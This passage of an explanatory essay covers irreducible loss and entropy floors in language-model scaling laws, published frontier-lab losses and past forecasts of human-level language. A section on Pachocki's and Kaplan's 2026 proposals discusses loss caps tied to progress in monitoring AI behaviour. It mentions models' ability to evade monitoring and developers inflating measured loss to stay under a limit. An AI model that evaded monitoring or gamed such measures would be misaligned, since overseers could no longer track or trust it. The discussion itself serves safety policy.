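The constant also differs between programming languages. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports fits to 420 models across seven languages, with the lowest constant for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. The paper attributes the lower constants to strict rules about syntax and types, which leave programmers fewer ways to write the same thing. But a low constant per token does not mean that a whole program contains little information, because predictable keywords required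 by a language can make programs longer and lower the average per token without reducing the total.

A different paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), also finds lower losses on code than on ordinary language. But its losses on code were still falling steeply as models and datasets grew, so estimating a constant for code may require extrapolating further.

### Mixtures, boilerplate and duplicates

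Developers usually train language models on a mixture of sources. As in the earlier example of stories and poems, the floor of a mixture is close to the average of its parts, weighted here by each source's share of the tokens. Uncertainty about which source a document comes from adds at most 0.69 nats per document when there are two sources, which is negligible when spread over hundreds of tokens.

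With the constants for FineWeb and StarCoder, a mixture containing 5% code has a floor of 2.10 nats per token. Raising the share of code to 30% lowers the floor to 1.77. That change of 0.33 nats is more than twice Epoch AI's correction to the Chinchilla constant, but it doesn't indicate whether English has become easier to predict.

Boilerplate, such as licence notices and website menus, has a similar effect. Suppose it makes up 5% of the characters in a collection and has an entropy of 0.05 bits per character, while the rest has 0.70. Removing the boilerplate raises the floor from the average of 0.67 to 0.70, although the remaining text is as predictable as before. Filtering can also lower the floor if it favours a more predictable kind of writing. That may be why the constant for FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the educational pages from FineWeb, is lower than the one for FineWeb.

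Duplicates lower the loss only if the model has seen another copy, either in training or earlier in its context. If the same page is in both the training and test data, a large enough model can memorise it, and the fit counts the memorised text as predictable. The constant then estimates the uncertainty that remains for someone who has already read many of the test pages. Removing duplicates should therefore raise the constant, by an amount that depends on how many there were and how much of them the models could memorise.

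### When the training and test texts differ

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate constant for each pairing of training collection and test set, for several types of model. This constant is the loss that a type of model would approach on the test set after unlimited training on the training collection. It includes any KL divergence that would remain, which can be large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured losses on the correct answers in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The fitted constant was 2.08 nats per token for models trained on FineWeb and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. Both groups of models were tested on the same answers, so the entropy of the answers can't explain the difference of 0.40 nats. Most of the difference probably arises because StarCoder consists of code,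 which teaches a model little about everyday situations.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They plotted each model's loss on one text against its loss on another, in bits per byte, and compared the curves for different kinds of model. Changing the training data moved the curve by an average of about 0.11 bits per byte. Changing the tokenizer moved it by about 0.005, and changing the architecture, model size, context length or training settings moved it by about 0.01. The curves also differed slightly between models trained on the Pile, a large public collection, and models trained on a version of it without duplicates.

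These results bear on the dispute about whether the constant depends on the architecture. Mamba models don't use attention, which transformers rely on. A Mamba model and a transformer, each with about 420 million parameters, were trained on 8 billion tokens of C4, and both had a loss of 3.17 nats per token on C4. A Mamba model of the same size trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.66 on the same test. This favours Barnett's view that the constant mostly reflects the text, although models with equal losses at this size could still approach different limits.

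### Predicting the constant from compressibility

Fitting a constant requires training many models. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, try to predict the constant for a new text from one already fitted to another text:

E(new) = E(old) + κ(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the gzip-compressed size per byte of the new text divided by that of the old text. The coefficient κ is unrelated to the exponent in the previous formula. The estimate of κ comes from training models on web text after merging similar tokens, which removes information from the context.

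The fitted constant for web text was 2.80 nats per token, and κ was 2.61. Hospital discharge summaries compressed to 0.54 times the size of web text, so the predicted constant was 2.80 + 2.61 × (1 − 0.54) = 4.00. The constant fitted directly to the summaries was 4.41, so the prediction was 9% too low. The 3% error bound in one of the paper's figure captions holds for the data exponent but not for the constant.

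A more basic problem with the prediction is that the formula gives a higher floor to more compressible text, when repetitive text should be easier to predict. Han and colleagues prove a version of the formula for a case where the context loses information but the prediction target stays the same. Switching to a new dataset changes both the context and the target. Discharge summaries use many stock phrases, so the next word should have lower entropy as well.

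The high constant of 4.41 probably reflects the models, some of which had fewer than a million parameters, rather than the entropy of the summaries. As a rough check, 4.41 is 1.59 bits per character at four characters per token. If gzip needs about 3 bits per character for web text, it needs about 1.6 for the summaries. So if 4.41 were their entropy, even an infinitely large language model would predict them no better than gzip does.

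### What converting to bytes removes

A tokenizer is reversible if a program can rebuild the original text exactly from its tokens. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reversible tokenizer leaves the total entropy of a text unchanged. Each text corresponds to one sequence of tokens, and both have the same probability. The floor in bits per byte should therefore be the same for every reversible tokenizer. A tokenizer that discards information, for example by converting capitals to lower case, lowers the floor because it leaves less to predict.

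In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues tested how tokenization affects scaling. They trained 988 models that group bytes into chunks inside the network, with average chunk lengths from 1 to 12 bytes. They also trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers, whose tokens ranged from single characters to groups of several words. All the models had a context of 8,192 bytes.

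The fitted constant was 0.703 bits per byte for the chunking models (95% interval 0.688 to 0.718) and 0.680 for the ordinary tokenizers (0.618 to 0.741). The intervals overlap, as expected if the constant is a property of the text.

The losses at a given amount of compute still differed after conversion to bits per byte. The table shows the best result for three of the tokenizers on C4.

| Training operations | Single characters | Standard tokenizer (4.57 bytes per token) | Multi-word tokenizer (6.16 bytes per token) |
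|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.064 | 1.068 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

Single characters did worst because a model needs more than four times as many steps to process the same text, so the same compute allows only a smaller model or less training text. Their disadvantage relative to the standard tokenizer shrank from 0.20 to 0.06 bits per byte as compute grew. Vocabulary size had a much smaller effect. Disabling 90% of the standard tokenizer's vocabulary raised the loss by 0.018 bits per byte at the lowest compute budget and lowered it by 0.001 at the highest.

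The formula behind these constants is

loss = E + L₀ × C^γ + F × ln²(T/T*)

where C is compute, γ is negative, T is the average number of bytes per token and T* is the best value of T for that amount of compute. The last term is the penalty for using tokens that are too long or too short. T* falls as compute grows. For ordinary tokenizers, the published coefficients put it below one byte by about 10²⁵ operations, which is impossible. For any fixed tokenizer, the penalty then keeps growing, and the formula eventually predicts that more compute makes the loss worse. So E is not the limit for any one tokenizer, and the agreement between the two constants is encouraging but holds only within the range of the experiments.

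Wang and colleagues compared models that read bytes with models that read ordinary tokens. The byte models had lower losses in bits per byte at the same number of parameters, but the token models had lower losses at the same training compute. Byte models perform more computation on each piece of text, and the token models closed most of the gap at equal parameters when they passed each token through the network four times. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the main byte models also used two training and design techniques that the token models didn't, but it suggests that the difference comes from computation rather than from a different irreducible loss.

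Bits per byte also depends on how a computer stores the text. Limisiewicz and colleagues doubled the length of English text by inserting meaningless bytes, and the loss at 10²⁰ operations fell from 0.960 to 0.492 bits per byte. The same effect occurs in Russian, where each letter takes two bytes and a translation takes about twice as many bytes as the English original. The loss for Russian was 0.461 bits per byte, or 0.92 bits for each byte of equivalent English. The total number of bits needed for the same content is therefore a better measure for comparing languages.

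### How context lowers the floor

Converting to bytes doesn't remove the effect of context length. A window of 2,048 tokens covers about 8,000 characters if tokens average four characters, but only about 2,000 if each token is a single character.

A short window raises the average loss because a larger share of its positions have little context. On the earlier hypothetical curve, where uncertainty falls towards 0.6 bits per character, a perfect predictor would have an average loss of about 1.01 bits with a window of 2,000 characters and about 0.87 bits with 8,000. More parameters or training data could not close that gap. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a 512-token window, which covers roughly 2,000 characters, so their constants are probably higher than they would be with longer contexts.

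Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that context length hardly affects how losses on two texts relate to each other. This does not conflict with the result above, because a longer context can lower both losses and leave that relationship unchanged.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that, as training data grows, different types of model approach the same curve of loss against context length. This suggests that loss falls with longer context because of the text rather than any particular model, but it does not establish what loss the curve ends at. The theory in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) assumes, rather than shows, that the best possible loss levels off at long contexts.

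*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* defines the floor for a long context as a conditional entropy, H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty about an output Y that remains when the input X is given. It estimates this floor at 0.46 bits per byte for web pages collected in August 2026, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. Its estimate for models given 512 bytes of context is much higher, at 0.593, though a difference in the text may also contribute to the gap.

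Supplying a related document C lowers the floor from H(Y|X) to H(Y|X, C), a drop equal to the information that C adds about Y. For example, the opening of a football report may not reveal the final score, but a table of results would. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides the floor into a part that more information could remove and a part that it could not, such as a writer's subjective choices. Even a complete specification for a computer program leaves some uncertainty about the code, because programmers can choose different variable names and layouts.

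Additional material cannot lower the total uncertainty by more than the information it contains. If a page's date, author and web address together contain 100 bits, they can lower the floor for a 5,000-character page by at most 0.02 bits per character. A full document can contain thousands of bits, so it can have a much larger effect if it overlaps with the text. For instance, the original of a translation removes most of the uncertainty about what the translation will say, though not about how the translator will phrase it.

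Fitted constants give only weak evidence of how low the floor can be when the input nearly determines the output. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a constant of 1.97 nats per token for FineWeb-Edu itself and 0.07 for the correct answers in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A low floor is plausible for ARC-Easy because most of its questions have one clear answer. But by the same fit, a model only 0.5 nats above its floor on FineWeb-Edu would still have a loss of 3.7 nats on the answers, so the value of 0.07 comes almost entirely from extrapolation.

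## What the losses of large commercial models show

Most of the models used to fit the constants are small by commercial standards. The largest commercial models should have losses closer to the irreducible entropy, where any flattening would be easier to see, but companies seldom publish those losses. OpenAI published a series of losses in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December. OpenAI's losses changed little for about three years and then fell quickly, so they had not reached the irreducible entropy when they levelled off.

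### Predicting GPT-4's loss

The best-known prediction of a large model's loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models using the same methods as GPT-4 but 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the fitted constant. The test text was code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss was very close to it. The company did not publish the value of c.

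The prediction tested the curve up to GPT-4's compute, but curves with very different limits can agree up to that point. The table shows two invented examples, 0.70 + 0.20 × C^(−0.10) and 0.50 + 0.40 × C^(−0.061), where C is compute divided by GPT-4's compute.

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Loss with a floor of 0.70 | Loss with a floor of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1/100 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
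| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.013 over the first three rows and predict the same loss for GPT-4. Much smaller runs would distinguish between them, but only if the same power law also held at that scale.

A fit can miss a floor even when researchers know it exists. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The best possible classifier would still make some errors on this task, so the true floor is above zero. Yet the main fit put the constant at practically zero, while other fitting methods allowed values up to about 0.2, because a change in the data exponent can offset a change in the constant.

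### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed the loss as a measure that AI developers could share. The accompanying chart gives "log-perplexity", the loss in nats per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

The series covers 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, GPT-4o and o1 had losses of about 0.904 nats per token, o3 had 0.902 and GPT-4.5 had 0.876. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably have such similar losses because o1 and o3 owe their reasoning ability to later training, which this measure leaves out.

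*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes the rest of the chart. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's. GPT-6.2's loss was far lower, and an unreleased internal model's was lower still.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

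At the end of 2025, someone looking only at this series could reasonably have put the floor slightly below 0.9. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the flat years. On this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity within a few months. gw considers this the default explanation but does not claim to have established it. It is consistent with the blog's interpretation that, except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

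A plot of loss against release date can flatten because a company stopped making larger or better base models. It can also steepen because the company used more compute, even if each extra unit lowered the loss by less than before. Raschka reads the chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, which is right for the period it covers. However, he would like to see the losses plotted against training compute.

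### Whether the drop is real

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses in the same direction and has little effect on comparisons between models. It would distort those comparisons if newer models happened to be especially good at the style of code in the sample.

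OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to the blog, the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, the loss per token would rise by about 0.027 nats even if the model predicted the code equally well. That is more than a year's improvement at the earlier rate, so the change could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. It can't explain the drop in 2026, which came long afterwards.

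Ord's objection about training data is harder to dismiss. Ord argues that recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on code by more than their general improvement would. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much data matters by training small models with combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. They scored the models on question-answering tests because they considered loss on a fixed text an unfair way to compare models trained on different data.

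In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another hardly changed the estimated relationship between loss and ability. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's drop comes only from a greater emphasis on code, though the open models may have been trained on a different mix of data from OpenAI's.

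Changes in training data also affect estimates of the floor, because the fitted limit depends on the training data as well as the test text, as in the fits by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. OpenAI's 13 models probably trained on many different collections, so their losses don't lie on one curve with one constant. Losses in a series of models could level off at the limit for the current training data, then fall again when the developer improves the data.

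### How far the losses are from a floor

At the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, the loss would fall by about 0.10 nats per token in eight months, from about 0.90 in February to roughly 0.80 by the autumn. The table shows how much reducible loss this would leave under three assumed floors.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4o, at 0.904 | GPT-4.5, at 0.876 | Autumn 2026, at about 0.80 | Share of GPT-4o's reducible loss removed by then |
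|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Below the floor | – |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | About half |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | About a fifth |

The value of 0.85 is close to the constant that Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted for public code, although they used different code and a different tokenizer. If 0.85 were the floor for OpenAI's test set, GPT-4.5 would have been within 0.03 nats of it in early 2025. The later models' losses rule out 0.85 as the floor, provided their training data did not include the test code.

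The data can't rule out a floor of 0.70 or 0.40, because both are below every loss in the table. A floor of 0.79 would also be possible if 0.80 were the lowest loss, but the internal model's loss is lower and may exclude it.

The amount of compute needed to lower the loss further would provide some evidence about which floor is more likely. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 4.5% around GPT-4o's level, and the loss follows a power law plus a constant. Getting from 0.904 to 0.80 would then take about 3,000 times as much compute if the floor is 0.70, and about 600 times as much if it is 0.40. In practice, better data and methods also lower the loss, so researchers would have to separate those effects from the effect of compute.

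All of these floors apply to OpenAI's code and tokenizer, so they are not direct estimates for English prose. The test set is also private, so outsiders can't score other models on it or check how closely the training data resembled it. For example, other parts of the codebase may call or copy the held-out code. If newer models trained on those parts, their losses would be upper bounds on entropy only for a predictor with the same background knowledge.

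Open models allow a more transparent comparison on recent web text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte. The paper bases the upper end of its range for the floor on this loss. If its fitted floor of 0.46 bits is correct, the model's reducible loss is only about 0.02 bits per byte. If the floor is at the lower end of the range, 0.38 bits, the reducible loss is 0.10 bits. So even when the text and the losses are known, the estimated reducible loss depends mainly on the assumed floor.

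### Anthropic's reply and the argument over a yardstick

Pachocki published the losses as part of a safety proposal. Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The reply includes a chart of Anthropic's own losses, which also fall over time. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

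Anthropic's losses don't help to locate OpenAI's floor. Each company tests its models on its own code, so, as oaoage reports, only the slopes can be compared, not the values. The slopes also depend on token length. If one company's tokens were 25% longer on the same code, its loss per token would be 25% higher at every date, and the yearly fall in its loss would be 25% larger. It is safer to compare how much each company's rate of fall has changed.

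Kaplan first objects that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers or actions. The table gives the losses alongside scores on AECI, an index of general ability.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

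*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second objection is that developers can change a model's measured loss through the way they train the model or format the test. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test containing a Z, even though the model could be extremely capable in other respects. A developer trying to stay above a loss limit would look for a subtler way to raise the loss. An inflated loss is still a valid upper bound on the text's entropy, but it would make the model look further from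 that entropy than its predictive ability warrants.

Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier than pretraining. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warns that developers could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Kaplan would instead track several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

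Ivanov's data can be used to estimate roughly how much the first objection matters. Among the 19 open models, scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points a year with loss held fixed, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Ability at a given loss therefore improved about 52% as fast as the frontier (95% range: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

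## Forecasts that wait for a fixed loss

Some forecasters choose a loss that they think represents human-level language, then extrapolate the trend in measured losses to predict when it will reach that value. Three early forecasts, from 2017, 2020 and 2021, used different targets and extrapolation methods.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's GPT-3, explains why a low enough loss might require human-level ability. A model first lowers its loss by learning which letters are common and how to spell words, then has to learn subtler things that affect few letters. For example, a model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right person gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, although any reader would notice the wrong guesses. By this argument, a model would have to understand what a person understands to predict every text as well as that person could.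 The essay puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. It also gives reasons the argument might fail in practice; for instance, the world might have too little text for a model to learn the rarer kinds of reasoning.

### A perplexity of 12

Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, looked for the perplexity at which a model's sentences would pass for human ones. They trained 24 models, from simple counts of word triples to large neural networks, on newspaper text. Each model completed 400 real sentences from their first eight words by repeatedly adding the most probable next word. On a crowdsourcing site, 288 people rated the completions, mixed with the original sentences, from 0 (clearly unhuman) to 3 (clearly human).

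A model's score was the number of its sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0. The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 per word and scored 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95. The researchers fitted a cubic curve to the scores and the logarithm of perplexity, then extended it to a score of 7.95, which it reached at a perplexity of 12. They concluded that language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research to reach human performance, or until 2027 to 2037. They did not show how they converted perplexity into years.

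The curve fits the 24 models well, but the target is far outside their range. On a logarithmic scale, the step from the best model's perplexity of 33.6 down to the target of 12 is almost half as long as the range from the worst model to the best. The scores are also erratic among the models with the lowest perplexity. One network with a perplexity of 35.9 scored 1.54, while another at 39.8 scored 2.91.

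The human score is also fragile, because it depends on how many real sentences people mistake for machine output. Suppose people gave 200 of the original sentences a 3 and 25 a 0, for a score of 8. If they had given only 15 a 0, the score would have been 13, and the curve would have reached it at a lower perplexity. Shen and colleagues attribute some of the zeros to technical terms and bad formatting in the original sentences.

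They also noted that a perplexity of 12 agrees with Shannon's lower bound. At 5.5 characters per word, 0.648 bits per character gives a perplexity of 2^(0.648 × 5.5), or 11.8. But Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits gives 142, so his full range provides little evidence about whether 12 is right.

The estimate of 12 for human perplexity spread anyway, and a 2020 presentation compared it with GPT-3's 20.5, which made GPT-3 look clearly worse than people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, point out that the two figures come from different collections of text. They consider this a small problem compared with the long extrapolation behind the figure of 12, and they reject that figure as an estimate of human perplexity.

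### 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3

A forum comment from 2020 started from OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-3 and smaller versions of it. Like Kaplan's laws, it has no constant term:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop-days and L is the loss in nats per token. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. The commenter assumed that people's loss would be about half that, or 0.86. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes about 2 million times as much compute (2^(1/0.048)). The commenter's figure was 2.2 million.

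The comment converted this into a date in two ways:

- **By compute:** the compute of the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months. About 22 doublings would take just over six years, until 2027. The commenter thought this a little unlikely.
- **By cost:** the training run would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of reaching a given performance halved every 16 months, it would fall to about $1 billion in 2038.

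The weakest step is the assumption that people's loss is half of GPT-3's. The commenter's main evidence was LAMBADA, a test in which the reader guesses the last word of a passage. OpenAI had estimated human perplexity on it at 1 to 2, compared with 3.0 for GPT-3. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, OpenAI gave no source for the human figure, which was probably an educated guess. People are also bound to do well on LAMBADA, because its designers kept only passages whose last word people had guessed correctly.

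*The Scaling Hypothesis*, which uses the same formula, also overstates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. It says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10) and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.30 nats, so the reduction was about 25%.

### Straight lines to Shannon's range

In 2021, Matthew Barnett extrapolated the record results listed on the website Papers With Code for several standard collections of test text. He used only collections with at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. For each, he fitted a straight line to the record losses over time and noted when it would reach 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 bits per character. These values bracket published estimates of the entropy of English, so a model that reached them would have a KL divergence close to zero.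 Barnett called this "human-level", but acknowledged that such a model would be superhuman at prediction.

Across the collections, the trend lines were projected to reach 0.6 bits at a median date of June 2022 and a mean date of December 2024. Some were projected to reach it within a year, but the line for single characters in the Penn Treebank wouldn't reach it until 2034. Setting the target anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits moved each date by a few years at most. Barnett concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two, with a best guess in the mid-2020s.

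Barnett listed several weaknesses. He had not estimated the entropy of each collection, the website depended on voluntary submissions, and some records came from models with extra training data.

Other forecasters expected similar dates. In 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus asked when a language model would first write at roughly a human level. The median answer from 36 people was June 2024, and they gave even odds that the date would fall between May 2023 and February 2027.

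### How the forecasts look now

The targets are easier to compare in bits per character. The conversions in the table use assumed lengths of 5.5 characters per word for Shen and colleagues and about four characters per token for GPT-3.

| Forecast | Published target | Bits per character | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2017 | Perplexity of 12 per word | 0.65 | 2027–2037 |
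| Forum comment, 2020 | 0.86 nats per token | About 0.3 | 2027–2038 |
| Barnett, 2021 | 0.6 bits per character | 0.6 | 2022 (median), 2024 (mean) |

Models have passed the first and third targets on some kinds of text. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, for example, had a loss of 0.48 bits per byte on web pages collected in August 2026. GPT-3 may have passed them in 2020, since its loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character. That loss is lower than the 0.7 bits that *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives for people, so the assumption that people's loss was half of GPT-3's was almost certainly wrong.

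GPT-3 was further from the target on other text, with a perplexity of 20.5 per word on the Penn Treebank, or about 0.78 bits per character. The date for reaching a single target therefore depends on the text, even for the same model. Another Metaculus question from 2021 asked for the lowest perplexity any model would reach by February 2023 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The community forecast was 15.5, and the result was slightly better, at 14.8. At 5.6 characters per word, that is about 0.69 bits per character, still above the 0.6 target eight months after Barnett's median date. However, unlike Barnett's records, the question excluded models with extra training data.

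The forum comment's target of 0.3 bits per byte may be unreachable. The study that tested DeepSeek's model estimated that the entropy floor for those web pages is well above that, between 0.38 and 0.48. The comment's compute figure, 2.2 million times GPT-3's, is about 7 × 10²⁹ operations. That is about 1,400 times the compute of the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI.

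The comment also assumed faster growth than followed. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2.2-million-fold increase takes nine years, which moves the date from 2027 to 2029. The formula without a floor would still predict a loss of 0.86 then, even if the irreducible entropy of the text were higher.

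### People are poor predictors

All three forecasts linked their targets to human-level language, but none had a direct measurement of how well people predict tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues measured this directly. In their first experiment, 60 people read random web pages and guessed each next token, seeing the correct answer after every guess. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same pages, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, did no better than average.

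Some of this gap comes from the unfamiliar tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, people came much closer to the models.

The second experiment estimated human perplexity. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so each of the 54 participants saw two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They stated how likely it was that the first candidate was the real one. A person might, for example, think the real token is four times as likely as the alternative. With ratios like this for enough alternatives, the researchers can work out the probability that the person assigns to the real token. By this measure, people predicted the next token less well than the small GPT-2.

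That result is less certain than the first. The participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring rule confusing. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier forum version of the study, notes that Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, which is lower than these participants achieved. Shannon's players may have been better or more practised.

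Together, the experiments suggest that models had become better than people at predicting web text by about 2019, when GPT-2 appeared, even though GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must give the right probability to every possible continuation. Much of the loss also depends on word choice and sentence structure, which matter little for most uses of a model.

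This makes it hard to choose a target loss. The loss that people achieve is too easy, because models reached it long before they could write like people. No person achieves a loss close to the entropy floor, so nothing ties that target to human ability. Later training makes the choice harder still, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores on tests of ability.

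### Why Barnett's dates moved so little

A falling straight line eventually crosses every value below its starting point. If a loss of 1.0 bits per character falls by 0.1 bits a year, it reaches 0.8 in two years, 0.6 in four and 0.4 in six. Lowering the target by another 0.1 bits always delays the predicted date by one year, however close the target is to the true floor. The line eventually reaches zero and then negative losses, which are impossible.

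Under a power law with a floor, by contrast, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year if compute grows by the same factor every year. If the reducible loss starts at 0.4 bits, it might fall by 0.1 bits in the first year, but it will fall by less each year after that and never reach zero.

The table compares three invented trends. All of them start at 1.0 bits per character and initially fall by 0.1 bits a year.

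| Target (bits per character) | Straight line | Curve with a floor of 0.4 | Curve with a floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.70 | 3.0 years | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.65 | 3.5 years | 5.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.61 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 14.8 years |
| 0.60 | 4.0 years | 6.6 years | Never |
| 0.40 | 6.0 years | Never | Never |

For a target of 0.80, the three dates are less than a year apart. For 0.61, they range from 4 to 15 years. Barnett's dates therefore differed little between floors of 0.4 and 0.8 bits because he fitted straight lines, which used each assumed floor as a target but did not level off near it. The small differences don't show that the date is insensitive to the floor.

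A straight line can still be reasonable over a few years, especially if better data and training methods offset the flattening. But its slope can change suddenly. A fall of 0.10 nats would have taken four and a half years at the rate METR's researchers measured for OpenAI's models before February 2026, but takes about eight months at the rate they measured afterwards.

### How an error in the floor changes the compute

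The Chinchilla formula shows how much extra compute a higher floor would require. Its reducible loss is A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a 1% larger model means about 1% less data. That change lowers the first term by α% of its size and raises the second by β% of its size. At the best division of compute, the two effects cancel:

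α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in the same proportion as compute grows. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives the rate at which the best model size grows: N is proportional to C^a, with a = β/(α + β). Putting this into A/N^α gives

loss − E = K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where K is a constant. Epoch AI's refit has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, so γ is about 0.18. Solving for the compute needed to reach a target loss gives

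C = [K / (target − E)]^(1/γ)

With 1/γ at about 5.6, halving the distance to the floor takes 49 times as much compute.

Suppose a forecaster assumes a floor of E, but the true floor is higher by δ. If nothing else in the formula changes, the compute needed rises by a factor of

[(target − E) / (target − E − δ)]^(1/γ)

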